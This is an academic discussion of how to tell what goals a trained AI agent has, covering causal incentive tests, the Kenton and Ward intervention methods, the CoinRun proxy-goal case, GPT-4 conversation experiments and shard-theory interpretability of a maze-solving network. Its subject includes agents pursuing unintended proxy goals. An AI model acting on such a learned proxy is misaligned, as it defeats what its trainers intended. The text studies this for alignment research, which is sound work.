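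A variable can matter to a decision because the agent should take account of it or because the agent can influence it to achieve a goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The number of graduate students in the class affects attendance, and the lecturer knows this number in advance, so it should influence the decision, but the lecturer cannot change it. The lecturer can influence attendance, which affects the test results. Illness among the students also matters, but the lecturer can neither foresee nor prevent it.

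Everitt and colleagues define both relations precisely. Let D be the decision, and let ε stand for all the chance factors in the situation. A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to some value x would change the decision in at least one situation:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. For influence, they consider what the utility U would be if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while everything else followed from the decision that the agent actually makes. They write this as U_{X_d}. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes (o), if under every optimal policy

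E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

A system can have an instrumental control incentive on X only if its diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. For example, a system that recommends posts to get clicks may have this incentive on the user's opinions, because posts can change opinions and opinions affect clicks.

The phrase "the agent goes for the wall" conflates the wall's position, which the game fixes before the agent moves, with whether the agent ends up at the wall, which depends on what it does. An agent can respond to the wall's position but cannot influence it, so only being at the wall can be a goal. If an experimenter moves the wall and the agent changes course, this shows only that the policy responds to the wall's position. The agent could respond this way whether being at the wall is its goal or the wall's position is just a cue.

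An instrumental control incentive doesn't separate means from ends either, since clicks and opinions both have one in the recommended-posts example. Whether a variable has one also depends on how finely the diagram describes the situation. If the only variable for where a coin-seeker ends up is "at the wall", then being at the wall is a means to the coin. If the diagram also has a node for position, then position is the means and being at the wall is a side effect.

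More importantly, these incentives are facts about a task. They describe what every optimal policy would do given a utility that the researcher has specified in the diagram, but we don't yet know the CoinRun agent's utility and are trying to find it out.

### Terminal edges

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using experiments on a system to infer a diagram of its decisions and goals. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

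To make this testable, they add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable in a causal model, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For a mouse on an icy floor, the mechanism behind its position includes how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism behind its decision is its policy. An experimenter can change either kind of variable. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a policy, changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't adapt. Moving it in every trial, so that the mouse can learn the new arrangement, changes a mechanism. The researchers who moved CoinRun's coin for a frozen agent therefore changed only ordinary variables, however many levels they used, because the agent could not learn from any of them.

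The procedure holds all the mechanisms fixed except two, varies one of the two and checks whether the other changes. If the agent's policy changes when the experimenter alters the mechanism behind some outcome, there is an edge from that mechanism to the policy. The edge is terminal if two conditions hold:

- the policy still responds after the experimenter has cut the outcome off from everything that it leads to;
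- the policy no longer responds after the experimenter has cut the agent's action off from everything that it leads to.

An outcome that is only a means fails the test when it no longer leads to anything. Cutting off the action's effects excludes systems that react to a change regardless of what their reaction achieves. If an outcome's mechanism has a terminal edge to the policy, the agent values that outcome for its own sake, and Kenton and colleagues label it a utility. They prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, chiefly that the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention and does not switch policies when switching would gain it nothing.

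### A mouse, some cheese and a mark

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ice makes it slip the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chance of getting the cheese is therefore

- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if the mouse chooses right;
- 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it chooses left.

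More generally, if p is the chance that the mouse goes where it meant to and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, choosing right instead of left changes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, the difference becomes −0.4, and a mouse that has learned of the change should choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays put but p falls to 0.25, because it would then usually slide to the side it didn't choose.

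The policy thus responds to the mechanisms behind both the position and the cheese, but only the edge from the cheese mechanism is terminal. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to adapt to how slippery the floor is, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model that could be cut off, so the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese is. It stops only if its choice no longer affects its position.

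We learn much more from a simple choice by seeing how it changes as p and q change than by comparing descriptions of the behaviour. When the system has only two possible moves, "it goes right" is about as short as a description can be, and attributing a goal hardly improves on it. Kenton and colleagues make this criticism of Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices method.

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss a feature that merely accompanies the cheese, but we can add one to their example. Suppose a yellow mark is on the same square as the cheese in every trial. The mouse sees the mark before it moves but cannot detect the cheese. Heading for the mark gets the cheese 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for always heading right, so a mouse that wants cheese should learn to follow the mark. A mouse that simply likes standing on yellow marks would behave the same way.

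Now suppose the mark is on the correct square in only a fraction r of trials. Following the mark gets the cheese with probability 0.25 + 0.5r, which falls below 0.70 when r is less than 0.9. A cheese-seeker that knows this should stop following the mark and always choose right. If r falls to zero, it should instead go to the unmarked square. The mark-seeker should keep going to the mark whatever r is.

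The mark could also be a means to the cheese, for example if it were a button that released the cheese when stepped on. Three changes to the set-up distinguish these possibilities, provided the mouse has time to learn about each change. The table shows whether the mouse should change its policy of heading for the mark.

| What the mouse is after | Cheese is only ever on the unmarked square | Mark jumps to the other side as the mouse sets off | Mark jumps, and cheese no longer depends on what the mouse does |
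|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, with the mark as a sign | Yes | No | No |
| Cheese, with the mark as a button | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being on the mark | No | Yes | Yes |

In the middle column, the cheese stays where it was unless the mark is a button, in which case the cheese comes from wherever the mark is. A terminal edge requires the mouse to chase the mark even when there is nothing further to gain from it, and only the mark-seeker does this. The mouse that uses the mark as a sign needs the mark to be in an informative place when it looks, but being on the mark is not even a means for this mouse.

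These two mice could have had identical policies before the experimenter changed anything. The test distinguishes them because one has learned that the mark is no longer a good sign, while its goal has stayed the same. A record of the CoinRun agent's behaviour could not provide this evidence.

The labels depend on which variables the researcher includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the researcher leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer would change the blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. Similarly, a researcher who modelled the mouse's position but not the cheese would conclude that the mouse valued the position for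 its own sake. This matters less when the dispute is between two outcomes, since the researcher can include both. But adding another outcome further downstream could still show that an apparent end is a means.

### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test of intention that requires changing less about the world. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

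The test excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. Let Y be a set of outcomes. The central condition is

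E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them].

If this holds for Y and for no smaller set, and the same is true of the set of situations in which the outcomes are fixed, the outcomes in Y were the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂. The test needs sets because an agent may have several reasons. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, and might still give if only one of these were guaranteed anyway.

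This definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utility, which are hard to examine in a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and follows its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Without the second assumption, an agent might keep its original policy just because the alternative was no better.

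Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments on CoinRun. By their account, when the researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on towards the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, and they conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

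Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the first agent intended to reach the wall. To test that, someone would have to guarantee that it reached the wall and see whether it then did something else. The three accounts of the agent predict different results across two tests, one that guarantees the coin and one that guarantees the wall. A coin-seeker that thinks the coin is beside the wall should change its behaviour in both tests, because the wall is its means of getting the coin. A wall-seeker should change only if the wall is guaranteed, and a rule-follower should not change in either test. The reported result with the coin therefore counts against the coin-seeker account but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

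Guaranteeing only that the agent reaches the wall would not separate the coin-seeker from the wall-seeker, because Ward and colleagues count means as intended. They consider this a strength of the definition. A robot that has to switch on an espresso machine to fetch coffee intends to switch it on. But under this definition, "the agent intended to reach the wall" could be true of an agent that wanted only the coin.

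The existing observations at the wall bear on this, although nobody designed them as guarantees. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues observed kept jumping against the right-hand wall after reaching it. If its goal had been to reach the wall once, it would have had no reason to continue. The jumping isn't evidence against a goal of staying at the wall, but the agent that Koch and colleagues observed walked through a permeable wall, which is evidence against that goal. An outcome therefore has to be specified quite precisely before anyone can guarantee it.

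There are also reasons to doubt the verdict about the coin. Putting a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but does not guarantee it, and an agent that steps forward to take it is still acting in order to get it. In the standard game, touching the coin also ends the level, so any agent that bumped into the coin would no longer travel to the end, whatever its goal. Ward and colleagues note that they could not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, so their result shows at most that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

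The most serious doubt concerns what the agent knew. Ward and colleagues describe a man called Louis who plans to kill his uncle and, on the way to his uncle's house, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. A coin-seeker that cannot recognise a coin by its appearance is in a similar position. An experimenter may have placed the coin within easy reach, but as far as the agent can tell, the coin is still beside the wall and the agent still has to go there. Ward and colleagues state the assumption they need, that the agent and its observers share the same causal model of the environment, but for the CoinRun agent this assumption is much of what is in dispute.

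### Why a frozen policy is a problem

All these tests depend on the agent being able to find out what the experimenter has changed, which a frozen policy with no memory can't do. Kenton and colleagues accept that a trained policy is in general not an agent by their definition, because it won't adapt to a change in how its actions influence the world. They treat thermostats the same way, because an existing thermostat would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room.

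Kenton and colleagues suggest counting the process that created a system as part of the agent. A thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have designed the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would be altered. A reinforcement learning policy and its training together are also an agent, because retraining in a different environment usually produces a different policy. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight into simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

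This may be true, but it gives the wrong answer to the question about proxy goals. Suppose we treat the CoinRun policy and its training together as the agent, and separate the coin from the wall in every level before training begins. The resulting policy will collect coins, just as agents did when they were trained with coins in varied places. Training therefore adapts to where the coin is, and favours going to the wall only while that leads to the coin. By the test for terminal edges, the combined system values the coin for its own sake. But AI safety researchers who say that the CoinRun agent pursues a proxy goal mean the trained policy, which ignores the coin, so a description of the combined system leaves out the goal they are talking about.

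Describing the training in more detail brings back something like a proxy goal. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple actor-critic set-up as two agents, a critic that values accurate estimates of reward and an actor that values a high estimate from the critic. The CoinRun agent's critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. One could therefore say that the actor, while it was learning, sought whatever the critic rated highly, which was in effect the end of the level. But after training ended, the actor walked through the permeable wall and past the point where the critic's estimate was highest, so it had not kept that goal in a form that worked in the new levels.

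*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) follows Kenton and colleagues' general approach when it applies Ward and colleagues' definition. It assesses intent at the level of design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. That may suit holding designers responsible, but nobody designed the CoinRun agent to head for the wall.

Another option is to use a policy's training history as a substitute for its beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal definition, on which someone acts with the intention of causing an outcome if they want it, believe the action might cause it and act because of that belief. Training made the policy favour actions that had led to reward, so the policy arguably acts on something like a belief about what those actions lead to. The paper concedes that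 this may be "stretching belief too far". It also takes the agent's desires from its reward function. The CoinRun agent would then want the coin simply because its trainers rewarded the coin, and no trained policy could have a proxy goal.

A third proposal does not require adaptation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) attributes an intention to reach some state when a policy is close to optimal for reaching it, and allows for deviations due to unfinished training or conflicting goals. This definition works for frozen policies. But like the predictive measures, it depends on how well a policy achieves an outcome in a given environment, so in CoinRun's training levels it could not show whether the policy intends to reach the coin or the wall.

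A better reply for defenders of the dispositional view is that a frozen policy can still respond to whatever it observes. Suppose the mouse trains with many values of p and q, and a display shows it the current values. After training, its policy is fixed but includes a response to each display. If the experimenter changes the ice and updates the display, the mouse chooses the other direction. Whether this counts as adapting a policy or following one large policy is partly a matter of how we describe it. Either way, the mouse's behaviour changes in the way that getting the cheese requires, which is what matters for attributing the goal.

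On this reply, a frozen policy has goals to the extent that it can detect relevant changes and respond suitably. The CoinRun agent does poorly by this standard, because its training gave it no reason to learn what a coin away from the wall means. But it can avoid new arrangements of pits and monsters, changing its movements to keep going right. This is some evidence for a goal of getting far to the right, though not for a goal that concerns the wall in particular. However, if the display shows only a few values of p and q, a table with one entry for each would pass this test as well as the mouse does. A table would be an unlikely explanation only if the system responded suitably to a wide range of changes, including unfamiliar ones.

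In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent's optimal policies for every mixture of simple interventions on its environment are enough to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. The result holds in almost all environments that meet certain conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding after someone rewired those mechanisms would need a model of what each one does. The theorem shows how to recover that model from behaviour when the utility is known, whereas the tests for goals assume that the agent has learned of each change. As with Stalnaker's paired definitions, an observer must know something about an agent's beliefs to identify its goals, and vice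 versa.

### Adaptation within a conversation

Language models make these tests much easier to carry out. Kenton and colleagues note that people are clear cases of agents partly because one can tell them how the consequences of their actions have changed. One can also tell a language model, and it may behave differently for the rest of the conversation although its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Adding a memory can make the change last longer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent in a simulated town whose program stored its goals and observations as text and fed them to a language model. Its goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the residents, asked what they would like to do and changed its plans to suit them. Its creators had written the goal into its description, so the example shows that the agent adapted its behaviour to pursue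 a stated goal, but it is not evidence about whether training produced a different one.

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In one exchange, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to seek emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user said an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help, since it changed its advice once help was certain.

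In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" and had the user ask what to eat for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it just agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting at the banana. They also told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then steered the user towards "monkey" and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it, so it pursued "monkey" only as a means.

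The banana test is more convincing than the ambulance test because it includes a version with an apple. GPT-4's replies could change with almost any edit to the text, but the apple version shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to end the hints. Ward and colleagues report no similar comparison for the ambulance test, such as a user having a heart attack who adds that a friend is on the way. All of these were demonstrations in individual conversations, and the researchers had to judge whether a change in wording amounted to a change in policy. They acknowledge that, under the behavioural definition, anything that adapts under intervention may count as having intentions, which would include a very broad range of systems.

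They report a counterexample of their own. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a simple application of the test implies that it had intended the user to know how to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. In that case it was like Louis, and the test went wrong because the observers had misjudged its beliefs. Or it may have understood from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, it may have intended to instruct the user. The added sentence was meant to hold one outcome fixed without changing anything else, but it may also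 have changed what GPT-4 believed or what it was trying to do.

A control could at least isolate the effect of the guarantee. The user could mention that the text is about C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee was not what changed its behaviour, and the original result would be no evidence of intention. But both explanations predict that refusal, so the control would not show whether GPT-4's beliefs or its goals had changed.

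## The shard view: several goals, each active in some contexts

One explanation for GPT-4's refusal to translate the C-4 instructions was that avoiding harm had begun to outweigh being helpful. On that explanation, GPT-4 has at least two goals, and their relative weight depends on the situation. Most of the measures described so far test for one goal at a time and work poorly when goals are mixed, as they were for the marker in Orseau and colleagues' grid that changed course for another balloon. According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, training normally produces such mixtures.

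### What a shard is

Pope and Turner first applied the shard view to people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, summarized their original post in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). According to the summary, reward forms human values, which are influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the joke-teller's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to see the friend or to tell the joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard.

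*Shard theory is it true for humans* retells another of their examples, in which a baby enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab at the juice pouch, to move around to find it and to model where it might be, because each helps the baby get juice.

*Shard Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks", whether biological or artificial. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits that implement it, so similar inputs are more likely to trigger it again.

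On the shard view, training strengthens whatever computations helped to bring about a reward, rather than selecting a goal as such. If a mouse gets its cheese by heading up and to the right and then turning towards something yellow, training strengthens both tendencies. Neither has to produce the maximum reward on its own, as long as the two together do. It would then be a mistake to ask whether the network controlling the mouse really seeks the cheese or the corner, because the question assumes a single goal. The network could have both, as a person can want both friendship and food. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A system of the second kind could pursue a proxy in some situations and the intended goal in others.

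### The mouse at the fork

The main evidence comes from a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network's behaviour and internal workings. The team, supervised by Turner, had already published a longer account on a forum under the same title (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

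In training, a mouse started at the bottom left of a randomly generated maze, and the cheese lay on a random free square in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million time steps. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, but at every step it receives an image of the whole maze.

In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse often went to it, but also often went towards the top right instead. In one maze, it turned towards the top right after coming within three squares of the cheese. In some mazes, it went to neither the cheese nor the top right.

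To find out what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to each. They ran the network on 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to three features of each maze:

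- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The regression's predictions of whether the mouse would reach the cheese were correct for 82.4 per cent of the mazes it had not been fitted to. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of all the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. Using the three features removes a little over a third of the errors that guess would make. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the network picks its moves partly at random.

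The mouse was less likely to choose the cheese when any of the three distances was greater, and the distance from the cheese to the corner had the strongest effect. Turner and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse made a detour of four squares to get cheese near the corner, and another where it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

A simple calculation shows why this is awkward for one obvious alternative. Suppose the mouse assigned a fixed value C to the cheese and K to the corner, and discounted both by a factor γ for every step it had to take. At a decision square d steps from the cheese and k steps from the corner, it would choose the cheese when γ^d · C > γ^k · K, or equivalently when

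d − k < ln(C/K) / ln(1/γ).

If only the number of steps to the cheese and to the corner mattered, a mouse that took the cheese in the first maze should also have taken it in the second, where the cheese was closer and the corner was presumably farther away. Shard theory explains the difference by similarity to training. All the rewards in training came from cheese near the corner, so cheese near the corner activates cheese-seeking more strongly.

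The effect of straight-line distance would also count against the simple calculation, since a mouse has to walk around the walls. But this is the least secure of the three findings. Steps and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are highly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. When the team repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance did not improve the prediction in some of the regressions.

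The researchers later sketched a more sophisticated alternative explanation with a single utility function. The mouse gets some value at every step from being near the top-right corner and a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this explanation would predict the details well but thought it should be tested fairly. The regression is evidence that the mouse's choice depends on the maze, but without such a comparison it is not evidence that several goals explain this better than one goal with a false belief.

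### Eleven channels

The network processes the picture through a series of layers. About halfway through, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. That makes 32,768 numbers, or activations, in all. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found 11 channels in which the pattern moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere.

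They tested whether these channels influence behaviour through the cheese's location by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If only the location matters, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze. The first row of the table gives the results over 200 mazes. The other two rows come from the forum post, which used 30 mazes and a different measure.

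| Channels replaced | What was measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking | Cases in which the likeliest move at the decision square changed | 11% | 40% |
| 11 cheese-tracking | Average change in the probabilities of moves | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | Average change in the probabilities of moves | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The contrast in the first row is large, although the 11 per cent is a sign that the channels also have some influence unrelated to the cheese's location. The forum post's contrast is much smaller, and a bit weaker than Turner would have expected. The post's measure averages over the whole maze, including the many squares where the cheese's location should hardly matter.

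Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse without retraining it. When they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had chosen by trial on one maze, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. It still found its way around the walls.

This control was only partial, and it worked best for targets near the route from the bottom left to the top right. To measure it, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. These are probabilities per move, so a mouse with a 0.647 chance of making the right move at each step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3 per cent of the time. Real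 cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either change, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team did not find.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector throughout the run made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at decision squares, but adding it had no effect. They constructed a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. This fits the idea of two separable influences, though one would expect researchers to be able to weaken an influence they can strengthen.

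### "Go to the top right… and then what?"

In a comment on the forum post, Turner argues that training can't have given the network the goal people often ascribe to it, which is to go to the top-right region instead of to the cheese. Reaching the region earned no reward, because the mouse still had to find the cheese somewhere in it. A network that only sought the region would have failed in many training mazes, whereas this one nearly always succeeded. Turner contrasts it with a network that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the corner square itself. That network learned to go to the corner, which was enough to get the cheese.

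Turner concludes that the 5-by-5 network learned several goals, and that pursuing only one of them, such as going to the corner, would not have maximised reward. He takes this as evidence against extremely confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximise reward in training. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the version he describes, in which reward always comes first and the network's other tendencies only break ties. That version would imply that networks just memorise their training data, which the commenter had never seen anyone predict.

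Turner's argument rules out "reach the region" as a full description of what the network does in training, but it doesn't establish that there are several goals. A mouse could want only cheese, expect to find it at the top right, and be less confident that a yellow patch is cheese the farther the patch is from there. This mouse would earn full reward in training. In the tests it would make a detour for a patch near the corner and walk past one far away, much like a coin-seeker that cannot recognise a coin away from the wall. The shard account explains the same behaviour by changes in the mouse's motivation rather than in its beliefs.

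In the forum post, the team is also more cautious about the two goals than Turner's comment might suggest. They answer "Not quite" to the question of whether the behaviour is a conflict between a cheese shard and a corner shard. They had expected to find those two goals and had dismissed other behaviour as exceptions, which they later considered a mistake. They still think the network has some kind of top-right goal, but they think its goals are richer than these two.

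### Belief or motivation in channel 55

When Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, set channel 55 to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, with no other visible change. The post raises the possibility that the team had found a "subshard", a part of the circuitry that motivates the mouse to seek cheese. A commenter asked why they called this motivation, since a channel that changes whenever the cheese moves looks more like part of the mouse's belief about where the cheese is.

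Grietzer answered that several channels encode the location of the cheese, but each seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. A single map of the cheese's location would not explain these apparent differences.

Turner replied more generally that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he means roughly the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. On this definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's location counts as changing the mouse's motivation. He added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that aren't themselves motivational, so it will feel strange to look at one of them and ask where the motivation is.

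The commenter agreed that motivation reduces to simpler parts and that editing a belief can redirect the mouse, but did not think that changing the beliefs of a more capable system, one that makes complicated plans, would reliably make it do a particular kind of thing, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Some other part of the system might allow that kind of control, and the commenter would call that part its values. Turner accepted this and said he was mainly interested in how motivational circuits are structured and what training produces them, rather than in controlling advanced AI by redirecting it from inside.

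Turner is right that no single component has to be motivational on its own, but this doesn't answer the original question. A belief also consists of simple operations, and the distinction between a belief and a motivation may depend on how those operations fit together. One way to distinguish them is by what the rest of the system can do with the information. If a mouse sometimes sought cheese, sometimes avoided it and sometimes used it as a landmark, a single representation of the cheese's location could serve all three behaviours. Editing that representation would change all three, and we could locate the motivation in whatever determined which one the mouse engaged in. As far as anyone has shown, the maze network uses the cheese's location only to approach the cheese, so it gives us little basis for separating belief from motivation.

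Some of the results still favour the commenter's reading. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored the implied location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The channels seem to specify a place, and later parts of the network seem to determine how much that place matters. The cheese vector also behaves more like a change in perception. It works in a different maze if the cheese is in the same place or nearby, but usually not otherwise, and adding it does not make the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Grietzer himself suggested that subtracting it makes the network locally blind to cheese. That doesn't fully explain the effect, because the mouse sometimes behaves differently than it does in a maze without cheese.

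### Shards, heuristics and reflexes

The definition of a shard is broad enough to include a reflex. A circuit that makes a mouse turn right whenever a wall is ahead is active in some contexts, steers behaviour and grows stronger when it leads to reward. Pope and Turner themselves describe human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics". If every such circuit is a shard, finding shards in a network doesn't show that it has any goals, and the rule-following account of the CoinRun agent also counts as a shard account.

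The juice example suggests a stricter notion, on which a shard amounts to a goal if, in the contexts where it is active, it produces whatever behaviour leads to a particular outcome. This is the dispositional view restricted to certain contexts. A baby who only grabs at a pouch in front of it has a reflex, but one who looks for the pouch, tries another way round an obstacle and keeps track of where the pouch might be is seeking juice, at least while the shard is active. The restriction also seems reasonable for people, who still have a desire for food even though they act on it only when hungry.

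The maze network partly meets this standard. In mazes it has never seen, it can find its way to cheese or to a place specified by an edited activation, whereas a reflex to move towards something yellow would leave the mouse stuck behind the first wall. But it reaches edited locations less often when they are away from its usual route, so it doesn't have a general ability to go to any chosen target.

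Later experiments on the same network suggest that the corner goal is weaker than the cheese goal. In a maze with no inner walls and no cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near the edges or other corners. In the middle, its preferred moves had no consistent direction. Adding cheese changed its behaviour near the cheese but had little effect farther away. Yet simple classifiers could detect from the activations in most layers whether the maze contained cheese, even when the mouse was far from it, so missing information does not explain the weak effect of distant cheese. This favours the idea that context determines when a goal is active, although information that a classifier can extract is not necessarily used by the network. An empty maze is also very unlike anything in the network's training.

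### Several targets, one mechanism

The cheese maze has only one kind of object to seek. A later study used Heist, a game in which the player has to collect up to three keys, open the matching locks and reach a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The researcher trained a smaller network than the one in the maze study for about 800 million steps, until it won almost every time, and then placed the agent at the centre of a cross-shaped maze with no locks. Each arm contained one of the three keys or the gem. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

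The agent's target in the full game depends on how far it has got, as one would expect if it had several goals, each active in different contexts. But the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, rather than a separate group for each target. The pattern was nearly the same for each item, and differed mainly in how high the activations were overall. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each item. When the researcher set these activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth, whatever was there.

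Raising or lowering every activation in a layer by the same amount also changed the target. In one layer, the agent chose the green key 94 per cent of the time after an increase of 4.8, and the red key 52 per cent of the time after a decrease of 5.8. Some of these changes probably put the network in states that never occur in normal play, so their effects may not reflect how it normally selects a target. The experiment with zeros is better evidence because zero is within the normal range.

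These findings support the claim that a network's target can vary with context, but not Turner's further claim for shard theory that goals consist of small circuits that one can manipulate separately. In Heist, a shared mechanism seems to move from one target to the next. One could describe this as four goals or as a single learned procedure for clearing the maze in a fixed order. Either description would predict the preference for the blue key even when there is nothing to unlock.

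### Whether the view can be refuted

If a theorist may add a new goal for every context, no behaviour can count against the theory. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* makes a similar point about ordinary preferences. If we observe only the course of events an agent brings about, we can always fit consistent preferences to it by ranking that course highest. Goals that depend on context make this even easier, and with a separate context for each observation, they explain as little as rewards for following a rule.

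The theory therefore has to specify the contexts in advance, and preferably derive them from the history of reward. Turner's team did some of this. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after accounting for the number of steps. Shard theory predicted that it would, whereas a mouse that simply discounted future reward would care only about steps. However, the result didn't hold up consistently in the second set of runs.

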